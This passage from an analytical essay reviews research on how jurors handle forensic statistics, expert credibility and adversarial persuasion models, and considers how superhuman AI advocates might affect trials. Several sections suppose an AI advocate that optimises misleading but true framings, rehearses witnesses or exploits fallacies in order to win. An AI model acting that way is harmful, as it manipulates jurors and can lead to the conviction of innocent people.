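| Committed the defence attorney's fallacy | 8% | 17% |
| Average estimate of the chance of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The two groups had the same information, but their estimates of guilt differed by 19 points. (The difference in the defence attorney's fallacy could be due to chance.) Both groups also gave the hair evidence too little weight. If the students had applied Bayes' theorem to their own initial estimates, their answers would have averaged 93 percent.

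In another experiment, 73 students read about a murder in which a suspect had the same blood type as the killer, a type found in 1 person in 100. A detective had put the chance of guilt at 10 percent before learning of the match, which should have raised it to about 92 percent. The students read an argument based on each fallacy. Twenty-nine percent thought the prosecution's argument was correct, 68 percent thought the defence's was, and only 22 percent rejected both. After reading both, they thought on average that the detective's estimate should be between 20 and 29 percent, depending on which argument they had read first.

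The two opposing arguments therefore did not cancel out and leave the students near the right answer. However, neither side gave the correct analysis, whereas a competent opponent at trial might give it.

*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) tested more ways of presenting a match to 541 American adults recruited online. Participants read about a sexual assault in which the police found either DNA or a shoeprint in the victim's bathroom. An expert gave the share of people or shoes that would match, a likelihood ratio, or a phrase such as "very strong support". The match was either very strong (1 in a million) or moderate (1 in 100).

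With shoeprints, stronger evidence led to more convictions only when the expert gave the share of shoes that would match. Raising the likelihood ratio from 100 to a million made no detectable difference. Thompson and Newman say in their summary that verdicts responded to the strength of DNA evidence whichever of the three forms the expert used to express it, but their main analysis of verdicts does not clearly support this.

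About half of the participants committed a version of the prosecutor's fallacy by agreeing that there was only one chance in 100, or in a million, that the trace came from anyone else. Seventy-five percent of those told what share of people would match made this mistake, compared with 62 percent of those given a likelihood ratio and 16 percent of those given only words. About half of all participants accepted the defence attorney's fallacy. Like many judges, participants were overconfident, rating their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average.

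The mistakes were closely related to verdicts:

| Statements accepted | Share who convicted |
|---|---|
| Prosecution-favouring mistake only | 32% |
| Neither mistake | 15% |
| Both mistakes | 5% |
| Defence attorney's fallacy only | 3% |

The mistakes may not have caused the verdicts, since people who had already decided could have accepted whichever statement suited their decision. The groups are also imprecise. The statement that the trace was a million times more likely to have come from the defendant than from "a random person" counted as a mistake, but it can be correct if "a random person" means one particular stranger rather than anyone else at all.

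Participants also thought a laboratory error was less likely when the profile was rarer, although the expert had told them that the figure did not cover such errors. A prosecutor could exploit this by quoting an extremely small number, which would distract jurors from the mistake most likely to convict an innocent person.

### A DNA case before 60 mock juries

The most realistic of these experiments used 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware. They watched a 70-minute film of a trial and then deliberated in juries of eight (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007, *Science in the Jury Box*). In the filmed case, a masked bank robber had thrown away his sweatshirt, and two hairs in its hood matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers and share it with their maternal relatives, so it identifies a person less precisely than ordinary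 DNA.

The prosecution's expert testified that the match excluded 99.98 percent of white men, which left about six men in the area. The defence's expert put the number at 57. Some people carry two slightly different versions of their mitochondrial DNA, so the FBI does not rule out a man whose sample differs at a single point. The defence's expert therefore argued that the calculation should include near matches.

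Before deliberating, the jurors answered an average of 5.6 out of 8 factual questions about mitochondrial DNA correctly. The defendant had mentioned a half-brother with a different mother. No lawyer or expert explained that this man could not be the source of the hairs, but 90 percent of the jurors knew this after deliberating.

The jurors had more trouble with a bad argument from the prosecutor, who said the near matches were irrelevant because the defendant himself had only one version of the DNA. About two-thirds of them rejected this argument on the questionnaire. But in the recorded deliberations, several repeated it, and one used it to return to the 99.98 percent figure.

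Many jurors also accepted a bad argument from the defence. Kaye and colleagues report that 40 percent committed the defence attorney's fallacy, agreeing that the DNA evidence was worthless because other people could have left the hairs. They estimate, very roughly, that 16 percent committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The lawyers' arguments may explain part of this gap, since the defence lawyer in the film argued the defence attorney's fallacy outright, while the prosecutor avoided the prosecutor's fallacy. They probably don't explain all of it, because Thompson and Schumann's students found the defence attorney's fallacy more convincing even when they had read arguments for both.

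The 40 percent may also overstate the problem. In deliberations, few jurors dismissed the match entirely. More said the other possible sources left them with a reasonable doubt, which is a legitimate view. One juror correctly combined the match with other evidence, without a formula, by pointing out that the 57 were "not 57 males of six foot tall, 170 pounds" with a scar.

Deliberation improved understanding only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.8 correct answers. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a later review, notes that jurors with less formal education gained the most. Deliberation also raised jurors' median estimate of the probability of guilt from 80 to 90 percent. Kaye and colleagues suggest that jurors may have been learning from one another how to combine the DNA with the other evidence. Or the jurors may just have been reinforcing the majority's opinion.

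In the published version of the comprehension study, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) conclude that most jurors can understand and use scientific evidence, though courts should expect some errors. That conclusion seems fair for a one-hour trial with two experts who spoke plainly, but it is weaker evidence about a trial in which an advocate has spent months making one wrong inference sound right.

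### Judging the quality of a study

Jurors must sometimes decide whether a scientific study is sound. In lawsuits claiming that the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer, they have heard about experiments on rodents and comparisons of people with and without the disease. Some juries have found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer.

Many people lack the basic knowledge needed to follow scientific and statistical evidence. Hans cites a national survey in which 60 percent of American adults could identify the value of a control group, a group that does not receive the treatment and so shows what would have happened without it. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Narina Nuñez reported in 2009 that mock jurors thought less of a study if it had no control group, but not if it had a confound, which is something other than the suspected cause that could explain the result. For example,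 if farmers who use a weedkiller also use more insecticide than their neighbours, the insecticide could be making them ill.

Jurors may notice a missing control group more easily than a confound, because they can see from a description of the study that the group is missing. To notice a confound, a juror has to think of another explanation for the result. An opponent's expert can supply one, but a party who cannot afford an expert may have to hope that a juror thinks of it.

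Jurors also judge studies by whether they like the conclusions. In an experiment that Hans describes, people read one study finding that the death penalty deterred crime and another finding that it did not. They found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and reading both made their opinions more extreme. Education may not prevent this. In a study of opinions about climate change, people who knew more science were more biased in judging the evidence. This weakens the case for special juries of educated people, even though jurors in Delaware with more schooling understood the DNA evidence better.

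### Aids for jurors

*Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2005) used the same 60 mock juries to test four aids. Some jurors could take notes or ask the experts questions. Others had a checklist to guide their decision, or a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary, a witness list and the checklist.

Jurors liked all four aids, including the two that made no clear difference to comprehension, note-taking and asking questions. Notebooks and checklists improved comprehension, though not in every analysis. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (2006) reports that jurors with both notes and a notebook understood more after deliberating than jurors who could only take notes. Hans points out that notes and questions have often helped in other studies. A one-hour film may be too short to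 show their value, because jurors can remember most of it without them.

The notebook could also help a superhuman advocate. Jurors take the experts' slides into the jury room, where nobody can object to them, so an advocate who designs better slides can keep persuading the jury after the closing arguments. A checklist from the judge does not give an advocate this advantage.

Arizona allows jurors to question witnesses and, in civil trials, to discuss the evidence with one another before the trial ends. Early discussion lets a confused juror ask what an expert meant while everyone still remembers the testimony. But the plaintiff's evidence comes first, so jurors could persuade one another of the plaintiff's view before hearing the defence. This risk is greater if the plaintiff has the more persuasive advocate.

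Judges can help jurors by explaining things clearly, and they do harm when they fail to. In a groundwater pollution case that Hans describes, the jurors asked what a question on the verdict form meant, and the judge's answer was confusing. They guessed its meaning wrong and gave inconsistent answers, so the court overturned the decision. But explaining how to combine probabilities may not be enough. In a 1999 experiment that Kaye and colleagues list, mock jurors given such instructions still gave DNA evidence too little weight. In a 2003 experiment they also list, people's answers became more accurate when they saw how many true and false matches to expect, as in the example of the broken window.

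Another option is a short lesson before the evidence begins. A Federal Judicial Center film for patent juries greatly increased viewers' knowledge of patents, according to Hans, but some patent lawyers complained that it favoured the patent office's point of view. Judges would face similar complaints about any lesson on statistics, since the choice of examples could help one side.

### Do these experiments underestimate real jurors?

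Critics of juries point to the fallacies and conclude that jurors often misread statistics. Defenders such as Neil Vidmar, Shari Diamond and Valerie Hans reply that the experiments leave out much of what helps real jurors. Many participants were students who read a few pages, heard no cross-examination and decided alone. The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Thompson and Newman's participants seemed to give the evidence much less weight when they had to state odds than when they chose a point on a printed scale.

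Defenders also have evidence from real trials. Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona. Jurors in those trials asked experts 257 questions. Only about 6 percent concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned what had caused the injury or loss. In the jury room, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

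The legal scholar Richard Lempert reviewed 13 complex trials and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. He blamed lawyers and judges for much of what went wrong in the others. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury awarded every plaintiff damages as if they would all become as ill as the sickest one.

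This evidence shows that jurors take experts seriously, but not that they understand them. A juror can ask a good question and misunderstand the answer. What counts as "defensible" also depends on Lempert's judgment, and judges and juries who agree in complex trials may both be wrong, as elsewhere. Errors also persisted under more realistic conditions. The Delaware jurors saw witnesses, heard cross-examination and deliberated, yet they accepted the defence attorney's fallacy more often than participants in several simpler studies, where rates ranged from 7 to 17 percent.

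Defenders of the jury system are probably right that most juries understand enough to reach a sensible verdict when both sides explain the evidence properly. The asbestos case shows what can happen when one side doesn't, and such failures would be more common if superhuman advocates faced ordinary ones. Because jurors rely on their best-informed member, striking one knowledgeable person, such as the accountant in a fraud trial, could weaken the whole jury's understanding.

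### Choosing how to present a number

An advocate who knows about these errors can exploit them without saying anything false. All of these statements about the DNA on the window are true:

| Statement | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "An innocent person would have a 0.01 percent chance of matching." | Helps the prosecution, because some jurors will take it as the chance of innocence |
| "The match is 10,000 times more likely if the defendant left the trace than if a stranger did." | Helps the prosecution, because some jurors will hear that the defendant is 10,000 times more likely to have left it |
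| "About 50 other people in the area would match." | Helps the defence, because some jurors will decide that the match proves nothing |

People tend to give a match less weight when the wording makes it easy to imagine someone else who matches, as "one person in 10,000" does and "a probability of 0.0001" does not. An advocate can also choose which population to count. About 5 people would match if only the 50,000 people in a town could have left the trace, and about 50 if anyone in a region of 500,000 could have, so the prosecution will talk about the town and the defence about the region.

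Human lawyers can do all this, but an AI advocate could be more systematic. *Perceived strength of forensic scientists’ reporting statements about source conclusions* ranked statements about a match by asking laypeople which of two sounded stronger. An AI advocate could run the same test on hundreds of wordings for a single case and give the best one to the expert. No experiment here has tested an AI advocate on forensic statistics, so we don't know how much it would gain.

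An opponent can object if a lawyer states the prosecutor's fallacy outright, because courts have warned prosecutors against it, but it is harder to object to a true number presented in a misleading form. The best reply is probably to show the jury a chart of the 51 people who match, then ask how many of them also fit the witness's description, lived nearby or had a motive. Hans and two colleagues recommend tables for this purpose. Lawyers can learn this method from the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019), which includes a worked example of both fallacies.

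Defence experts who attack the reliability of a forensic method have had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment that Hans describes, a defence expert who discussed error rates in fingerprint comparison did less to counter the prosecution than one who said the print was too poor to judge. In a 2024 experiment, however, a defence expert weakened firearms evidence by describing research on its limits. Cross-examination alone may do little. Kovera and colleagues found in 1999 that it did not make students better at telling good research from bad.

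A correct explanation may also be less persuasive than another fallacy. Thompson and Schumann suggest that a lawyer worried about the prosecutor's fallacy "might do well to fight fallacy with fallacy", since the defence's fallacy convinced far more people. An AI advocate whose only goal was to win might do that. If the judge told the jury the number of matching people before either side spoke, both fallacies would be easier to spot.

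## Deciding which expert to believe

In the pollution suit, one hydrologist might blame the northern factory and another the southern one. Jurors who cannot check either computer model have to decide which expert to trust. They can choose sensibly if they have the right information about the experts, but courts seldom hear the most useful information, and a good advocate can shape much of the rest.

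### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Only specialists can check most of the statements in an expert's argument, so the novice usually cannot judge it directly. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might help.

One way to choose between experts is to compare how they perform in argument. If the factory's hydrologist answers every objection and the residents' hydrologist leaves several unanswered, a juror who understands none of the answers can still infer that the factory's expert probably knows more. Goldman puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, because "well-coached witnesses" can give them without knowing much. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide when people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial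 trials.

A novice can also count how many other experts agree, but this helps only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose a hydrologist would blame the northern factory 80 percent of the time if it was responsible and 20 percent of the time if it was not. If she blames the factory, the odds that it was responsible are multiplied by four, so a juror who began at 50 percent should move to 80 percent. A second, independent hydrologist who agrees multiplies the odds by four again and takes the juror to 94 percent. But if the second hydrologist repeats whatever the first one says, the juror should stay at 80 percent, even if a hundred others do the same.

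In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that opinions that aren't independent can sometimes add weight. One reason to agree is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. But a juror would need to know how the follower chose.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, since a degree or licence shows that established experts think the holder has mastered the field. They help little if the whole field is unsound, as bite-mark analysis was in Ray Krone's case, or if both sides' experts have good credentials.

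Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of studies funded by drug companies. In a trial, though, each expert usually works for one of the sides. Experts may also not notice their own bias. When researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had.

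Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to believe them. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. A juror, however, cannot investigate a witness's past predictions, and many questions in lawsuits can never be checked this way because the event in dispute, such as the solvent leak, cannot be observed again.

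Some philosophers object that it takes expertise to use such evidence well. A juror who hears that a witness has published 45 articles may not know whether the journals are any good.

### What jurors do when testimony is hard to follow

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the *elaboration likelihood model* to explain when people examine an argument closely. Listeners who are both motivated and able to do so take the central route, and better arguments persuade them more. Those who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on *peripheral cues*, such as credentials or confidence, that have no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

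In a 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues, people heard a proposal for compulsory final exams. If the exams would not affect them, they were much more willing to accept the proposal from a national education commission than from a high-school class. If the exams would affect them, they responded to the quality of the arguments, regardless of the source.

Jurors are usually motivated to evaluate an expert's arguments, but they may be unable to when the testimony is complex. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His expert used either plain terms, such as "liver disease", or technical ones, such as "hepatomegaly", and had either impressive or modest credentials. Graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions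 conveyed the same information.

| Plaintiff's expert | Found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Credentials helped the expert who was hard to follow but not the one who spoke plainly. With plain language, modest credentials seemed to do better, but that could be chance. The study had just 12 to 16 people in each group, so the difference in verdicts between the technical versions is only three or four people. Nobody cross-examined the experts, and the participants did not deliberate.

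High pay can make an expert less credible to jurors. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments in which mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who charged high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. Jurors have reason to suspect such experts, but the suspicion can mislead them in a small field, where the best specialist may be expensive and in demand. The effect may also be unreliable, since JD Supra's *Experts Shoot Back at Hired Gun* describes a 2021 study in which pay made no difference to credibility.

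Confidence helps a witness up to a point. In 2009 Robert Cramer and colleagues found that mock jurors thought an expert most credible when he was moderately confident. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that people believed a confident eyewitness more than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake. After that, they believed the witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail more. A cross-examiner can therefore use a witness's confidence to discredit him, but only by finding an error that jurors can recognise.

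Real jurors describe a more careful process than relying on cues. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and concluded that the jurors had considered both the expert and the content of the testimony. But people do not always know what influenced them. For example, the federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

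Newer and larger experiments also suggest that credentials matter less than Cooper and colleagues found. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, had 1,853 mock jurors read about a murder trial with DNA evidence. The participants thought an expert with a doctorate knew more than one with a bachelor's degree, but this did not consistently affect their verdicts. Only their satisfaction with the expert's explanation consistently predicted how they voted. In the first experiment, each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale nearly doubled the odds that a participant would convict.

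Participants in that experiment gave their verdict before rating the explanation, so some of this link may come from the verdict influencing the rating. A satisfying explanation can also be wrong. If jurors rely on how satisfying an explanation is instead of on credentials, an advocate who explains things well has more influence over them, because rewriting an explanation is much easier than earning a doctorate.

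Jurors can recognise a better expert when they know enough about both. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) reports an experiment with 218 people in which a psychologist testified that a convicted murderer would be violent again. In the careful version, the psychologist had interviewed the man for 15 hours and had independent specialists verify the opinion. In the careless version, the psychologist had spent 30 minutes with him and asked a law enforcement official to verify it. Careful work raised the expert's persuasiveness by about 23 points on a 100-point scale, and a likeable manner raised it by about 13. Neither clearly changed whether participants chose a death sentence. The paper also describes a 2020 experiment in which people who received full information about an expert paid particular attention to track record, impartiality and whether other experts agreed.

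Expert evidence in court often leaves out how accurate the expert is and whether other experts would agree. In *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, Martire and van Golde (2026) examined the reports and testimony of 11 prosecution experts in an Australian murder case from 2013. Ten described their training, but only three gave any information about their accuracy, and only one about whether other experts would agree. The defence called no experts. This was a single case, and seven days of the transcript were missing, but jurors who heard evidence like this would have had little except credentials and manner by which to judge the experts.

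### Whether cross-examination and opposing experts help

The Supreme Court in *Daubert* trusted cross-examination to expose weak expert evidence, but cross-examination has done poorly in experiments on flawed research methods. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a 2019 study by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera, in which 192 mock jurors heard a psychologist testify about an intelligence test. In some versions the test was less reliable, or the psychologist had known what result to expect, which can bias the scoring. The psychologist admitted under cross-examination that this expectation could make the result invalid, but the jurors still did not become better at telling sound testing from flawed testing.

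Chorn and Kovera accept that a different cross-examination might have worked. In two earlier studies, cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, which is an easier flaw to understand.

Cross-examination may be better at exposing bias, which jurors can recognise without scientific training. Scurich and Thompson (2019) tested this on jurors at a county courthouse in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*. The jurors were less likely to convict when the prosecution's forensic expert admitted knowing irrelevant details about the case that could have influenced the analysis.

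An opposing expert could explain a flaw more fully than a lawyer can through questions. However, when Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, tested this in 2008 with a written trial transcript, the opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony instead of more alert to flaws. Invented figures show why the distinction matters:

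| | Jurors who accept a sound study | Jurors who accept a flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% |
| Opposing expert makes jurors doubt everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Opposing expert teaches jurors to spot the flaw | 70% | 40% |

When jurors doubt experts in general, the side without the burden of proof benefits. A company that caused an injury could win by hiring an expert to attack a sound study, even if jurors found that expert no more believable than the plaintiff's. But leaving out the opposing expert doesn't solve the problem, because jurors may then never hear about a real flaw, as happened in the asbestos case that Lempert reviewed.

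### Experts who do not belong to one side

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert. The expert reports to both sides, either side can cross-examine the expert, and the judge may tell the jury that the court made the appointment. In 1996 the judge coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support the claim that implants caused immune system diseases.

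Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about one in five federal judges had ever done so. Many thought that finding experts was the parties' job. A court-appointed expert does not work for either side, but may still hold a minority view or be wrong, and jurors may be slow to doubt someone the judge chose.

Each side could also pay for an expert who doesn't know which side is paying. An intermediary chooses the expert and passes on the case file. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed a staged medical malpractice trial to 275 mock jurors and found that having a blinded expert roughly doubled a party's odds of winning. Jurors were right to value the blinding, since it removes one source of bias. But a party that dislikes the opinion could keep it secret and ask for another, so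 the jury would also need to know how many experts the intermediary had consulted.

Australian courts often question opposing experts together, a practice called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and list what they agree and disagree about. At the trial they sit side by side, and the judge, the lawyers and the experts can ask questions. One expert can immediately point out a mistake in the other's answer, without a lawyer having to understand it first.

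The method has spread to England, where judges who have tried it mostly like it. Their approval is weak evidence that it leads to better decisions, since judges may enjoy a clear discussion that leads to the wrong conclusion. Most of the experience also comes from trials without juries, and jurors watching might side with the faster talker.

### If an AI system prepares the witness

No published study appears to have tested how mock jurors respond to experts prepared by AI, so we can only infer how AI would affect Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Performance in argument would probably lose the most value, because an expert could practice cross-examination with an AI system for weeks before a trial, working through thousands of questions until they had a good answer to each.

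Answering objections well is a sign of knowledge only because experts who are wrong find it harder. In an invented example, an expert who is right answers every objection in 60 percent of trials, and one who is wrong does so in 20 percent:

| Who has AI preparation | Right expert answers everything | Wrong expert answers everything | What a juror at 50% should believe after a perfect performance |
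|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 20% | 75% likely to be right |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 51% likely to be right |
| Only the wrong expert | 60% | 90% | 40% likely to be right |

If both experts have prepared with AI, the juror learns almost nothing from how well they testify. If only the expert who is wrong has done so, a perfect performance is a reason for distrust, but a juror who doesn't know about the preparation will see it as a reason for trust. An AI cross-examiner could restore some of the difference between the experts' performances by finding harder objections. But it might also ask a question that no hydrologist had considered, and even the expert who was right could have no answer.

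AI can search thousands of potential expert witnesses for the one who best suits an advocate's case. An advocate might ask it for a hydrologist who already holds the opinion the case needs and who has excellent credentials, a modest fee, a likeable manner and few previous court appearances. Everything the jury heard about this witness would be true, because the AI would have selected for these qualities rather than invented them.

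The same kind of search can produce misleading agreement. If 2 percent of the 2,000 hydrologists qualified to testify hold a mistaken view, a party that needs two or three witnesses can choose from 40. Those witnesses may even have reached their view independently. To learn what the field thinks, a court would have to ask a random sample of hydrologists, chosen by neither party. It should also ask how they reached their opinions, because ten experts who all relied on the same AI system could share its mistakes.

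AI could make an expert's interests easier to uncover. In federal civil cases, a hired expert must normally disclose the fee and list other testimony from the past four years. An opponent's AI system could read all of that testimony and report, for example, that the expert had sided with the manufacturer in 58 of 60 cases. It could also pick out two sentences that seemed to conflict, which is easy to do with anyone who has testified that often. Jurors would learn more from the full count than from the two sentences.

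A track record is probably the hardest to fake, provided the party does not choose the cases it is based on. In the Australian murder trial, such a test revealed errors to the jury that rehearsal could not have hidden. A bloodstain expert classified stains in front of the court, and then conceded that some of the classifications given earlier in the case had been wrong.

In the pollution suit, a judge could check a method's error rate by testing it on unseen spills, and the same test could help jurors compare the two hydrologists. Suppose one identifies the right source in 36 of 40 spills and the other in 24. When they disagree, the more accurate hydrologist will be right about 86 percent of the time, provided that those rates hold for the present case, only the two factories could be responsible, and the experts' errors are independent. Jurors could use that result without understanding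 groundwater. But such tests cost money, and a new drug or a one-off accident may have no past cases to test anyone on.

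## Weighing two opposed cases: what formal models predict

Jurors who cannot check either hydrologist's computer model still hear each side attack the other's case. Economists have modelled when this should lead a poorly informed tribunal to the truth. In the most favourable models, even a naive jury gets the right answer, but only if the two sides are well matched and the jury can check what they tell it. A superhuman advocate could outmatch its opponent and make claims the jury cannot check.

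### A prosecutor with no opponent

A prosecutor can get a perfectly rational judge to convict many innocent people without lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an invented trial. The judge and the prosecutor both start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance the defendant is guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

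The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The prosecutor must then report the full results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does best with a looser test, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. In 100 trials, it works like this:

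1. Thirty defendants are guilty, and the test incriminates all of them.
2. Seventy are innocent. The test incriminates three-sevenths of them, which is 30, and clears the other 40.
3. Of the 60 people it incriminates, 30 are guilty. The chance of guilt after a bad result is therefore 30/60, or exactly 50 percent, and the judge convicts.

The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

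This works because the judge must either convict or acquit. Bayes' theorem requires the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt to average out at the original 30 percent, and they do, since the estimate ends at 50 percent in 60 percent of cases and at zero in the other 40 percent. But the prosecutor loses nothing when the judge becomes certain that a defendant is innocent, because the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway. The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate, since it leads to 70 correct verdicts in 100, the same as acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence.

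A higher standard of proof limits the damage. If the judge convicted only when at least 90 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions, 30 of guilty people and three of innocent ones. Matthew Robertson points out that real judges seem to consider wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals. He finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion. If the prosecutor designed a test for a judge who convicts at 80 percent, a judge who requires 90 would convict no one, because the people it incriminated would be only 80 percent likely to be guilty. An AI advocate that had read all of a judge's past opinions might be less likely to make that mistake.

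### Adding an opponent

An opponent can take away the prosecutor's advantage. The simplest case involves facts that each side can prove. Suppose both sides in the pollution suit have the same ten documents, four pointing to the northern factory and six pointing away from it. The residents' lawyer shows the judge the four, the factory's lawyer shows the six, and the judge sees all ten. A judge who heard only the residents' lawyer would have to be suspicious enough to ask what was missing, but with both lawyers there, a judge who never thinks about their motives would do as well as a suspicious one.

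Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a general version of this in 1986. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) summarises their result as showing that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests lets even an unsophisticated decision-maker decide as if fully informed. Parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model can omit facts but cannot invent them. A seller, for instance, can prove that a product meets one standard without mentioning that it fails a stricter one.

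In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) add a defence lawyer to their trial and let both lawyers order any investigation at no cost. If the prosecutor orders the loose test, the defence lawyer can order a second one that separates the 30 innocent people it incriminated from the 30 guilty ones. If the judge is unsure but leaning towards acquittal, the prosecutor gains from more testing. Until the judge is certain, one of the lawyers always has a reason to investigate further, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium (the only outcome that neither lawyer would want to change).

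| Who investigates | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor only | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Defence only | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Both | 30 | 0 | 100 |

(A defence lawyer working alone would gather no evidence, because the judge already intends to acquit.)

The result depends on each lawyer being able to add to what the judge knows but not subtract from it. For this to hold, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that investigations are free, that both lawyers have access to every kind of investigation, and that neither starts out with private information. They also assume that the judge can take in everything without effort, so neither lawyer can hide the other's evidence under useless messages.

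Opposed interests are not always enough, even under these assumptions. If a court awarded damages in proportion to the probability that the factory had leaked the solvent, looking for more evidence would not change either side's expected payment, so neither would have a reason to do it. Opponents may also want to keep the same secret. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the only question is whether the CIA tortured a terrorist to get a confession. Both lawyers would prefer that terrorist groups not learn about the agency's methods, so the judge may never find out for certain.

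Laboratory evidence supports the basic predictions. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) had people play both versions as a game. Players with no competitor chose noisy tests, as the theory predicts, and persuaded the other players. Two competing players revealed more information in total.

### A biased jury and selective evidence

In real trials, evidence costs money to find, and jurors may start out biased. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial with both problems. In the model, the jury still decides as if it were fully informed, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence.

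Botelho explains their model in terms of coin flips. The strength of the plaintiff's case is the share of flips that would land heads. Each side pays for its own flips, and the plaintiff shows the jury only heads while the defendant shows only tails. The jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample. It is also biased, as if it had already seen some flips before the trial.

The jury gets the right answer because evidence for the truth is cheaper to find. Suppose the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The plaintiff needs 1⅓ flips on average to get a head, and the defendant needs four to get a tail, so a tail costs three times as much. Let *H* be all the heads the jury has in mind, including the imaginary ones it started with, and *T* all the tails. Its estimate is *H*/(*H* + *T*). One more head raises the estimate by about *T*/(*H* + *T*)², and one more tail lowers it by about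 *H*/(*H* + *T*)². Each side stops when another piece of evidence would cost more than it gains. If both have the same amount at stake, this happens when

*H*/*T* = cost of a tail / cost of a head = 3,

and the jury's estimate is 75 percent. The bias disappears because the parties adjust to it. If the jury starts with ten extra imaginary tails, the defendant simply buys ten fewer real ones.

Not every bias disappears this way. Botelho describes a 2000 study in which Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino modeled a bias that multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it. A juror with this bias might count each of the defendant's exhibits twice. In their model, competition fails to remove the bias and can make it worse. Eloquence could work similarly if a superhuman advocate made every exhibit on one side seem more important than it was.

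### When one side has the better advocate

Froeb and Kobayashi's result also depends on both sides paying the same for each flip. If one side has an AI system that searches millions of documents cheaply and the other does not, the odds that the jury settles on are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two sides' costs. In the 75 percent example, the true odds are 3 to 1. If the defendant's flips cost a third as much as the plaintiff's, the jury ends up at even odds:

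| Cost of the defendant's flips, compared with the plaintiff's | Jury's estimate (correct answer: 75%) |
|---|---|
| The same | 75% |
| Half | 60% |
| A third | 50% |
| A tenth | 23% |

No one in this example has lied or shown the jury anything false.

If both sides had the AI system and their costs fell to a tenth, the estimate would be correct again. But each side would spend about as much as before, so the jury would have roughly ten times as much evidence to review. Real jurors might not be able to review it all, and then an advocate could indeed bury the other side's evidence.

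### When the tribunal cannot check a claim

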